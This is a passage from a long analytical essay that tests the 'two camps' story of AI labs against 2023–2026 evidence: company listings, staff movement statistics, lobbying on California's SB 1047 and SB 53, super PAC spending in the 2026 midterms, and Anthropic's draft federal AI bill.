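The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026. "Given everything happening with safety," he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He also said that OpenAI had to be free to act in ways "not obviously in the interest of our business" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

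Safety may not have been the only reason. Ma noted that the New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was already leaning towards waiting until 2027. A major consideration then was that shares in SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, jumped after it listed and then quickly fell sharply. Markets were still volatile in September. Altman may have been sincere, but delay also suited OpenAI financially, which could have made his explanation easier to give.

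Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. In its prospectus, it warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a warning few companies have given about their own products. Nolan valued the company at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the day of the listing, far above the $1.27 trillion in the Chinese report cited earlier, possibly because the two counted shares differently. By the end of the month, its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion.

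These two decisions are the opposite of what people would expect from the two-camp story. They would expect the commercial company to rush to the stock market and the safety company to avoid investors who might press it for quick profits. Listing doesn't prove that Anthropic cares less about safety, since the race to the top takes a great deal of capital. But if OpenAI had listed that autumn while Anthropic waited, many people would have said it confirmed the story.

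The companies' formal arrangements for control are also more alike than the story suggests. Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and ordinary shareholders do not choose most of the directors at either company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of Anthropic's, and the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's. But when OpenAI's directors used their legal power to fire Altman in November 2023, he quickly returned, which is a reason not to rely too much on either arrangement.

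### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs

Google DeepMind doesn't fit easily into either camp, which may be why people who describe the industry this way often leave it out. It belongs to one of the world's largest sellers of advertising, but Hassabis has warned about the risk of extinction as plainly as Altman or Amodei has. The company publishes a safety framework and a good deal of safety research. Yet in spring 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and dozens of British politicians accused the company of breaking an international commitment.

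Musk is even harder to place. He sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission, and in March 2023 he signed the letter asking labs to pause. He set up xAI the same month. In July 2025 xAI released its model Grok 4 without publishing a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized it. Berkowitz called Musk's support for Amodei a shock because Musk had not joined earlier industry-wide calls to slow down. That overlooks the 2023 letter, but it fairly describes how xAI had behaved since.

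Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models for years, which let anyone run and alter them. People who worry about AI's dangers disagree about whether open models make AI safer, so Meta has no obvious place on a single scale from commercial to safe.

On 29 September Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia accepted the same voluntary terms at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by each company's board. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the industry needed to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Basu (2026) was more critical in Axios's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summing up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering giving the accord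 legal force. While the terms remain voluntary, signing them is poor evidence of how a company will behave, especially since companies with such different records all signed.

No Chinese developer took part in the exchange of 12 September, and Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having the same change of heart. But seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. In September 2026 the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The Chinese labs' main influence on the other companies is the fear that they will catch up, and that fear limits how far Amodei's plan goes.

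### Whether differences at the margin matter

Some critics think the companies' similarities matter more than their differences. A lab that spends longer on safety risks losing customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't, and a lab that loses enough of them has little influence. On this view, a company's beliefs have only a small effect on its conduct. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, called a race for market share and investors' cash "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He was willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, and he opposed letting the industry police itself. The changes to the safety frameworks are good evidence for this view, because both companies made them with rivals in mind despite starting with different reputations.

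Amodei accepts that commercial pressure can drive a race to the bottom, but denies that it decides everything. In his November essay he objected to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the odds by how they train, test and guard their models. He also described a race to the top in hiring. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

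He gave no figures, and outsiders can't easily check a claim about private conversations. Some public evidence suggests that practices spread. On 12 September Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and according to Amodei, the White House accord recommended similar steps less than three weeks later. But the government and an alarmed public were pushing in the same direction, so it is unclear how much Anthropic's example contributed.

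*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that by trying to lead, Anthropic encourages rivals both to copy its precautions and to hurry. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and that a company in second place can still set an example to some extent. Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's precautions are "woefully inadequate", so getting rivals to copy them isn't worth speeding up the field.

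To illustrate the disagreement between the two with invented numbers, suppose five labs each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a more careful sixth lab, with a 2.5% chance, is deciding whether to join them.

| Situation | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The sixth lab stays out | 22.6% |
| It joins, and the others don't change | 24.6% |
| It joins, and its example lowers each of the others to 4% | 20.5% |
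| It joins, and its competition raises each of the others to 6% | 28.4% |

In this example, a sixth lab adds some risk of its own even if it is twice as careful as the others, so joining is justified only if it makes them safer. Real labs' risks aren't independent, since they copy one another's methods, and a careful lab might also invent defences that protect people from other labs' AI. Once the sixth lab exists, its precautions lower the total risk. If the other five stay at 5%, the total is 24.6% with a careful sixth lab and 26.5% with one that is no better than the rest. Someone can therefore believe that Anthropic should never have been founded and still want it to keep all its precautions.

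## Effects on who works where

Amodei's race to the top in hiring works only if people choose employers partly for their reputation on safety. If enough people do, the two-camp story could become self-fulfilling, with cautious people moving to one company and impatient people to another. Counts of job changes show a flow from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to Anthropic. They are much weaker evidence of why people moved, because in the same years Anthropic was growing faster than its rivals and its shares were rising sharply in value.

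### How a reputation could confirm itself

Under the proposed mechanism, people who worry about AI apply to the company known for sharing that worry. Once there, they change what it does, for example by running more tests or objecting to a launch. Outsiders notice, the company's reputation grows, and more worried people apply. Meanwhile, the company they left becomes less cautious. Any of these steps can fail; for example, a company might hire hundreds of worried researchers and ignore them.

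Lazzaro (2024) made an early version of this argument in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, when Leike moved to Anthropic. His new job was almost identical to his old one, which suggests that he was choosing between employers rather than kinds of work. But he had led a safety team and had just criticized OpenAI in public, so his move is weak evidence about the average engineer.

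Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, suggests that the people Anthropic hires may restrain it. A former employee, he thinks the company pursues power but avoids anything that would make it look bad to its own staff or to the thinkers it admires, "which is why they keep hiring them!" Vendrov was there about three years ago, when the company was far smaller, and the essay is openly speculative.

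Some people with the expected beliefs do seem to work at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, noted that when Coxon left, key colleagues who remained at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. They may have held that view before they joined or adopted it there.

The best test would be to ask people who had offers from both companies at similar pay how they chose. Without that, one could check whether safety researchers move to Anthropic at a higher rate than engineers with equally marketable skills, and whether Anthropic's decisions change after they arrive. The best-known counts of job moves don't separate safety researchers from other technical staff, and they can't show what anyone did after changing jobs.

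### SignalFire's figures from 2025

The most quoted figures come from a venture capital firm, SignalFire (2025), which analysed public LinkedIn profiles. It found that 80% of people who had joined Anthropic at least two years earlier were still there at the end of their second year. The figure was 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Meta's figure covers the whole company because its AI division has no separate LinkedIn page.

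Fortune (2025) described the 80% as the retention rate for employees hired "over the last two years", but according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, SignalFire counted people who had joined between 2021 and early 2023. They joined before Altman's firing made the two camps famous, so the figure can't show whether the publicity attracted anyone to Anthropic, although the publicity may have helped to keep people there. The group was also small. If it had 150 members, Anthropic's lead over DeepMind would be three people.

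SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. It didn't publish the number of moves or the headcounts it used. It expected some of the difference, because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had many long-serving staff. It credited the rest to autonomy, flexible working, clear career paths and engineers' liking for Claude. Its explanation doesn't mention safety, although people often cite these ratios as evidence that safety attracts talent.

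### Allowing for size and growth

A raw ratio of moves can mislead when one company is much bigger than the other, because a bigger company has more people who could leave. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Staff who leave for the other firm | 40 | 10 |
| Share of staff who leave for the other firm | 0.67% | 0.5% |
| Arrivals from the other firm, as a share of staff | 0.17% | 2% |

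Four people move from the large firm to the small one for every one who moves the other way, but an employee of the large firm is only 1.3 times as likely to switch as an employee of the small one. The 40 arrivals still make up 2% of the small firm's staff, so they could affect its culture even if the small firm is barely more attractive than the large one.

SignalFire's 8 to 1 ratio could compare either raw counts or rates per employee, because its phrase "more likely" is ambiguous. If it compares raw counts, and OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, then OpenAI's engineers were about 2.7 times as likely to switch as Anthropic's. If it compares rates, it needs no adjustment for company size.

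Huxiu's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026), a Chinese profile of Anthropic, gives another count of 44 people moving from OpenAI to Anthropic and nine going the other way. It describes its sources only as public reports, interviews and podcasts, and the count's origin is unclear, as are the period and the jobs it covers. Adjusting for the same threefold difference in size would reduce the ratio from 4.9 to about 1.6. The flow favours Anthropic on any of these figures, but by much less than the headlines suggest.

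Growth distorts a different measure, the number of people a company hires for each one who leaves. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that compiled public information on 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies in August 2026. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one it lost, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. But Zeki also found that research and engineering staff had grown by roughly 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. If a company grows by a fraction *g* in a year and loses a fraction *d* of the staff it started with, then

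arrivals per departure = (*g* + *d*) / *d*

If all three companies lost 10% of their staff a year, growth alone would give them hiring ratios of about 16, 11 and 4. Anthropic's actual ratio is higher and the other two are lower, so Anthropic probably does keep its staff better. The actual ratios imply that Anthropic loses about 7% of its staff a year and OpenAI about 21%. These estimates are rough because they combine average growth over several years with hiring ratios for a single year.

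SignalFire's next report, in August 2025, is hard to reconcile with Zeki's analysis. According to OODA Loop's summary, Anthropic was hiring 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google. A company that grew by 152% with a ratio of 2.68 would have to lose about nine-tenths of its starting number in a year, which is inconsistent with 80% of people staying for two years. SignalFire and Zeki must be counting different people or different periods. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) ranked Meta first based on the same SignalFire report, saying Anthropic and OpenAI were too small and too new to assess.

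### Moves that don't fit

Most people who leave OpenAI don't seem to be choosing between two camps. TalentProfile's *OpenAI Talent Pipeline 2026* (2026), which summarizes data Live Data Technologies gave Business Insider, reports that they have gone to more than 150 companies. Only a handful of employers have hired more than 15 of them since 2023, including Anthropic, Meta, Google and Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up Murati founded after leaving OpenAI.

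People who leave DeepMind also go to a range of companies. In the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta's safety grade was in the D range, so the search for a more careful employer doesn't easily explain why researchers leave DeepMind. Some of them do dislike commercialization, but for reasons other than safety. One former engineer told Nolan that people had joined a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing research, another change that a scientist can resent without fearing AI.

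Individual moves go in every direction. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, left Anthropic after five months to join Murati's start-up, as Goldman (2025) reported. In June 2026 Google lost two researchers within a day of each other. Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. The chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever founded, left for Meta.

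Some moves do look like people sorting themselves into the two camps, with safety researchers going to Anthropic and product and marketing people going to OpenAI. Brandom (2026) wrote in *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* that Anthropic was still drawing alignment researchers away from OpenAI. In November 2026, Cat Wu, who ran the product side of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and Austin Lau, who had joined Anthropic as its fifth marketing employee, left for OpenAI, as Sina reported in *Anthropic又一骨干投奔OpenAI，首位增长营销员工也走了* (2026). But a few well-known cases can't establish that this pattern is typical, and reporters are more likely to notice moves that fit a story they already know.

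### Meta's offers and the value of shares

In summer 2025 Meta tried to hire researchers from most of its rivals for a new superintelligence lab. Multiple sources confirmed signing bonuses of $100 million to Fortune (2025). Amodei said that many of his employees had turned Meta down and that some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg", according to Burleigh (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*. He refused to match the offers. Huxiu puts Anthropic's losses to Meta at two people. By comparison, a list of 44 people in Meta's new lab showed that 40% of them, or about 18, had worked at OpenAI, as Sohail, in *Anthropic Co-Founder Says Meta Attempted The Same Multi-Million-Dollar Tactic*, reported. (This 44 has nothing to do with the 44 who reportedly moved to Anthropic.)

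Turning down $100 million is better evidence of conviction than an ordinary job change. But OpenAI was larger, and nobody can tell whose staff refused more often without knowing how many offers Meta made at each company. People at firms with no particular reputation for safety also refused.

Staying at Anthropic was also a good investment. OODA Loop described it as a $170 billion company that August, and by the following June its valuation was $965 billion. Employees couldn't have known this, but they may well have expected their shares to rise. The current and former DeepMind staff who spoke to Nolan attributed departures partly to cash offers, low morale, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. OpenAI also used money to keep people. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* mentions retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and stock that new employees could keep sooner.

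Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that researchers want computing power, influence over what a company builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach. Some also want to earn as much as possible before AI can do their jobs. Researchers with these motives can also care about safety. For example, a researcher who wants to study dangerous behaviour in the best models needs computing power, and may also think that a company that does this research well will be worth a lot.

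Anthropic's listing in November 2026 may make it easier to tell which employees stayed mainly for the money, since they will have less reason to remain once they can sell their shares.

### Advice to people who care about safety

People who want to reduce the risks of AI have received conflicting advice about working for the companies that build it. The best-known adviser is 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism. In its 2023 guide to working at leading AI labs, it treated such jobs as a good option for some people but warned that some roles could do harm, especially those that mainly make models more capable.

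In July 2024, soon after the public learned of OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, the LessWrong writer Raymond Arnold urged 80,000 Hours to take OpenAI off its job board. Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied that he had lost confidence that OpenAI was prioritizing existential safety. He wrote that the board had dropped OpenAI roles with a looser connection to safety and now listed only its security jobs and direct safety work. It kept those listings, he explained, because a listing was not an endorsement of the employer. Advice like this can make OpenAI's product teams less cautious if it keeps cautious engineers from joining them.

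The case for working inside a lab is that insiders have access to the most advanced models, see problems before the public does, and can object before a decision is final. OpenAI staff have twice shown that they have power when enough of them are ready to leave. Executives dropped the "countries plan" after several employees talked about quitting, and a threat by more than 700 people to follow Altman to Microsoft helped bring him back. Neither episode shows that a single safety researcher can change a launch date, and Leike could not get the computing power he wanted even though he led a team.

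Bengio (2026) addressed his open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He wrote that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing research he loved. He asked them to think honestly about whether they wanted to take part in work that might be bringing humanity close to disaster. In his view, safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and sometimes gives way to the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that each company or country must win the race because only it can be trusted.

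Bengio acknowledged "real reasons to continue", above all insiders' far greater access to information and resources, and said he was not judging those who stay. He was also recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. It had just won commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, and he wrote that it lacked time and people. His interest in recruiting doesn't make his argument wrong. Critics of LawZero's approach doubt that it can catch up with the frontier in time to matter.

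The main objection to Bengio's appeal is that only people who care about safety would follow it. If 300 of a lab's 3,000 researchers would resist a reckless decision and 200 of them resign, the share who would resist falls from 10% to under 4%, unless the lab hires similar people to replace them. Hubinger, who thinks AI could kill everyone, has stayed at Anthropic. Bengio's side can answer that the 300 were not stopping anything, and that their presence makes the lab look more responsible than it is. Robinson's complaint that he and his colleagues were too busy to consider big changes supports that answer. The disagreement is largely about whether insiders ever change decisions that matter, which is hard for outsiders to judge because they rarely learn about a launch that someone quietly prevented.

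People who leave an AI company can also evaluate AI systems from outside instead of joining a rival or building a different kind of AI. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in partly by luck. Outside evaluators used to see much less than employees did. If companies keep their promises to admit evaluators, those evaluators could have much of an employee's access without helping to build the next model.

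### Anthropic beyond 5,000 employees

Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's first employees came from the AI safety community, and many came from effective altruism. The company now has more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told her that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

At Zeki's figure of 152% annual growth, about 60% of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at any time would have arrived within the past 12 months, even if nobody ever left. If the company began with 300 people from the safety community and all of them stayed, they would now be at most 6% of the staff. Some of the later recruits surely share their views, but no public count exists.

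The jobs have changed as well. Haranas (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* that the company's senior hires that year included Microsoft's president of AI platform and a former head of data centre construction at Meta. Anthropic was also investing $100 million in a network of firms that help sell and install Claude. It needs such executives to run a business of its size, and nothing suggests that they are careless, but they had good reasons to join that were unrelated to the fear of extinction.

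A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Amodei has expressed concern that new recruits are coming for the money rather than the mission. If he is right, Anthropic's reputation for safety now has less effect on who works there than it did when the company was small and its shares were risky. The founders and early employees could still set its policies, since a few people at the top usually influence policy more than the average view of 5,000 employees does.

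## Effects on lobbying and legislation

In American politics, people have used the two-camp story mainly to question each other's motives. Opponents of regulation say the safety side spreads fear to gain power, and supporters say the commercial side buys politicians so it can sell dangerous products. Both charges have some factual basis. But the labels often fail to predict who supports a particular bill, and companies protecting their revenue would have done much of the lobbying even if no one had used these labels.

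### Politico's reports on policy fellows, autumn 2023

In October 2023, Politico's Brendan Bordelon wrote about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in Washington. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of Horizon, whose fellows worked on AI for congressional committees, for the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at think tanks. Bordelon described them as part of a network that was steering lawmakers' attention towards future catastrophes and away from present harms such as bias. Critics he interviewed thought that requiring a licence to train the most advanced models, a policy the network favoured, would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had ties to Open Philanthropy, from smaller competitors.

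Horizon replied that it promoted no policy agenda and that the offices, not its funders, directed the fellows' work. In December Politico reported that the think tank RAND had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy the same year. The order required companies to tell the government when they were training very large models. RAND said that officials had asked for its technical advice and that giving it was RAND's job.

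That month Politico also reported on a different group of AI fellows in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed them there with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. So both "camps" were paying for congressional staff, and OpenAI was one of the funders on the industry side.

These articles established who paid whom, which the public needed to know, but they were weaker evidence of influence. A fellow who already believes that AI may cause a catastrophe doesn't need a funder's instructions to say so, and a senator who disagrees can ignore the fellow. Congress never created the licence that the critics feared, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so whatever influence the network had produced little lasting law. The articles did help opponents of regulation, who could now answer a warning about AI by asking who had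 funded it.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, set off the first big legislative fight over catastrophic risk from AI. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage through, for example, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

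| Who | Position in 2024 | What the two labels predict |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton | Supported it | Support |
| OpenAI, Google, Meta | Opposed it | Opposition |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Opposed it | Opposition |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave it lukewarm approval | Strong support |
| Elon Musk, owner of xAI | Supported it | Opposition |
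| More than 100 current and former staff of frontier labs, including OpenAI and Meta | Supported it | Depends on the employer |
| SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union | Supported it | Nothing |
| Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and start-up founder | Opposed it | Nothing clear |
| Nancy Pelosi and eight other Californian Democrats in Congress | Opposed it | Nothing |

The labels predict the first three rows well. But the simpler rule that companies and their investors resist regulation of their own products also explains the opponents in those rows, without reference to anyone's beliefs about extinction.

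Anthropic fits neither rule. In July it objected that the bill could be enforced before any harm had happened, and asked legislators to rely more on penalties after harm occurred. Wiener accepted many of its changes. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic was not certain of this. Some safety advocates thought the company had weakened the bill and then declined to fight for it. Anthropic's supporters could answer that every other large lab that took a public position was trying to defeat the bill, and that even qualified support from a company the bill would regulate was worth having.

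Musk's support for the bill is hard to explain by his record at xAI, which later released a model without a safety report. He had warned about AI for years, so his support may have been sincere. He was also suing OpenAI, and the bill would have bound both OpenAI and xAI.

Many of the bill's opponents did not think of themselves as protecting profits. Li and others argued that if Meta could be liable for what strangers did with a model, it might stop giving its models away, which would hurt universities and start-ups that could not afford to train their own. Wiener narrowed the liability for altered models but did not persuade these critics. They disagreed with the bill's supporters mainly about whether open models do more to spread dangerous abilities or useful research, a question that the labels "commercial" and "safety" do not settle.

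Newsom objected that the bill regulated models based only on their size and cost, even though a smaller system used in a hospital or a power grid might do more harm. Industry had lobbied him hard, and he may have chosen the reason that offended the fewest people. Still, he argued that the bill set the wrong threshold, not that AI development should move faster. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder law, also by Wiener, that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it.

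### David Sacks and the regulatory capture argument

In October 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay comparing AI to a creature in a dark room. He wrote that a child who turns on the light usually finds a pile of clothes, but this time the creature is real. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, answered on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups.

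Regulatory capture means that a company or industry shapes rules for its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation normally works this way, because a few firms care intensely about a rule while the public hardly notices it. The usual mechanism is a fixed cost. If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $50 million spends 20%. The large company may gain more than it spends if the law keeps the start-up from taking its customers.

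This can happen without anyone lying, as Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay that borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's story of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted the ban because they sold alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's version, people who sincerely fear AI are the Baptists, and chief executives who want protection from competition are the bootleggers. Evidence that Anthropic's staff are sincere therefore doesn't refute his argument.

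Amodei replied a week after Sacks's post. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from most of its requirements. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also listed areas where Anthropic agreed with the administration, including much of its AI plan. Clark said he found the attack perplexing.

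The exemption is the best reply to Sacks's argument that strict safety laws protect the leading labs. A rule that costs a large company $10 million and a start-up nothing helps the start-up, if only slightly. SB 1047's threshold of $100 million for training a model worked in much the same way. OpenAI, Google and Meta also lobbied against SB 1047, though they should have lobbied for it if Sacks were right.

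This reply has limits. Li's objection shows that an exempt start-up can still lose if a law makes the models it builds on unavailable. A growing company also crosses the threshold eventually, and the lab best placed to challenge Anthropic may be one that has just done so. The reply also works only for laws that exempt small firms and add to the duties of large ones. A weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws could benefit the leading labs without burdening start-ups. Sacks, who himself wanted the federal government to override state laws, didn't mention that kind of capture.

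### Donations and the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future began in August 2025 as a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) described it as a $100 million effort that would support Sacks's position on regulation and back candidates from both parties.

According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), Leading the Future's main committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, more than 99% of it from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife, Anna. The committee's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers the period to the end of 2025, lists $25 million from Andreessen and Horowitz's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, and $12.5 million from each of the Brockmans. Leading the Future reported another $25 million from the firm in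 February 2026. OpenAI itself does not appear among the donors.

Brockman also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026). The gift was about a quarter of what the committee raised in the second half of 2025. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, attributes the donation to Brockman and his wife jointly, and notes that many of the committee's donors could benefit from Trump's policies. Brockman has said that he and his wife give to support American innovation and better relations between government and the technology industry. Both accounts could be accurate, but neither shows whether the couple got anything in return.

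Public First, a network on the other side, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to an associated non-profit, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. The condition matters less than it seems to, because a group that receives money for its other work can spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns. Leading the Future also has an affiliated non-profit, which does not have to name its donors.

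Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, told readers that the industry was "split into two camps" and put the total spending of AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 races. She and Molly White, who tracks the technology industry's political spending and wrote *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), give these results for some of the contested races:

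| Race | Leading the Future's network | Public First's network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), including money from a pro-data-centre group | None listed | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
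| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | None listed | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |
| Colorado 8th District | None listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | None listed | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican), in his primary | Marques lost the general election |

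The New York race came closest to a direct contest between the two camps. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future set out to make an example of him. It spent more than $8 million, and he came second. But *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the winner and Democratic nominee, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future may have had more success if its aim was to frighten other legislators, but the bills they decided not to write cannot be counted.

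In the Florida race, the "safety" network supported the Republican and the "commercial" network supported the Democrat, so the camps don't match the parties. Some AI money also falls outside both camps. White lists a conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, that spent about $1 million on a losing Senate candidate in Michigan and smaller sums elsewhere. The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger AI rules, helped defeat a Republican whom Leading the Future had backed in her primary.

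After New York, the two big networks became cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. He and the experts he interviewed attributed this to public anger over data centres and jobs. Graham's opponent in South Carolina attacked her over data centres, not extinction, calling her "Data Center Darline". Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The election results can't prove him right, because Democrats did well across the country and would probably have beaten some of these Republicans anyway.

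### Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would have had 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. The draft would have let labs pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results. It would also have overridden some state AI laws.

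Politico noted that the draft's wording resembled California's SB 53. However, SB 53 uses similar figures to define the risks a company must plan for and report, whereas the draft used them to limit when the government could act. A threshold of 50 casualties is sensible for requiring plans and reports, but an official who must show that such a disaster is imminent before stopping a release may have to wait too long.

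Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. He argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model, and that passing it might use up Congress's willingness to act. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than no bill, because it would override so much state law. Bores, who had received $15 million worth of help from a network Anthropic supported, also criticized the draft.

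Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that policymakers had asked what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill. He wrote that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, and that some of Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) answered that people in Washington take a circulated bill as a request, so a weak one becomes the point from which everyone bargains down. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic said it would revise the text.

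Nathan Calvin ended a list of complaints about Anthropic with the draft, part of which he read as an attempt to prevent states from blocking dangerous AI. Amodei replied that criticism of companies as large as his is a healthy feature of a free society, but he asked Calvin to weigh the draft against Anthropic's support for SB 53. He said the company had backed the bill when AI regulation was unpopular and the politics were dangerous for it, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

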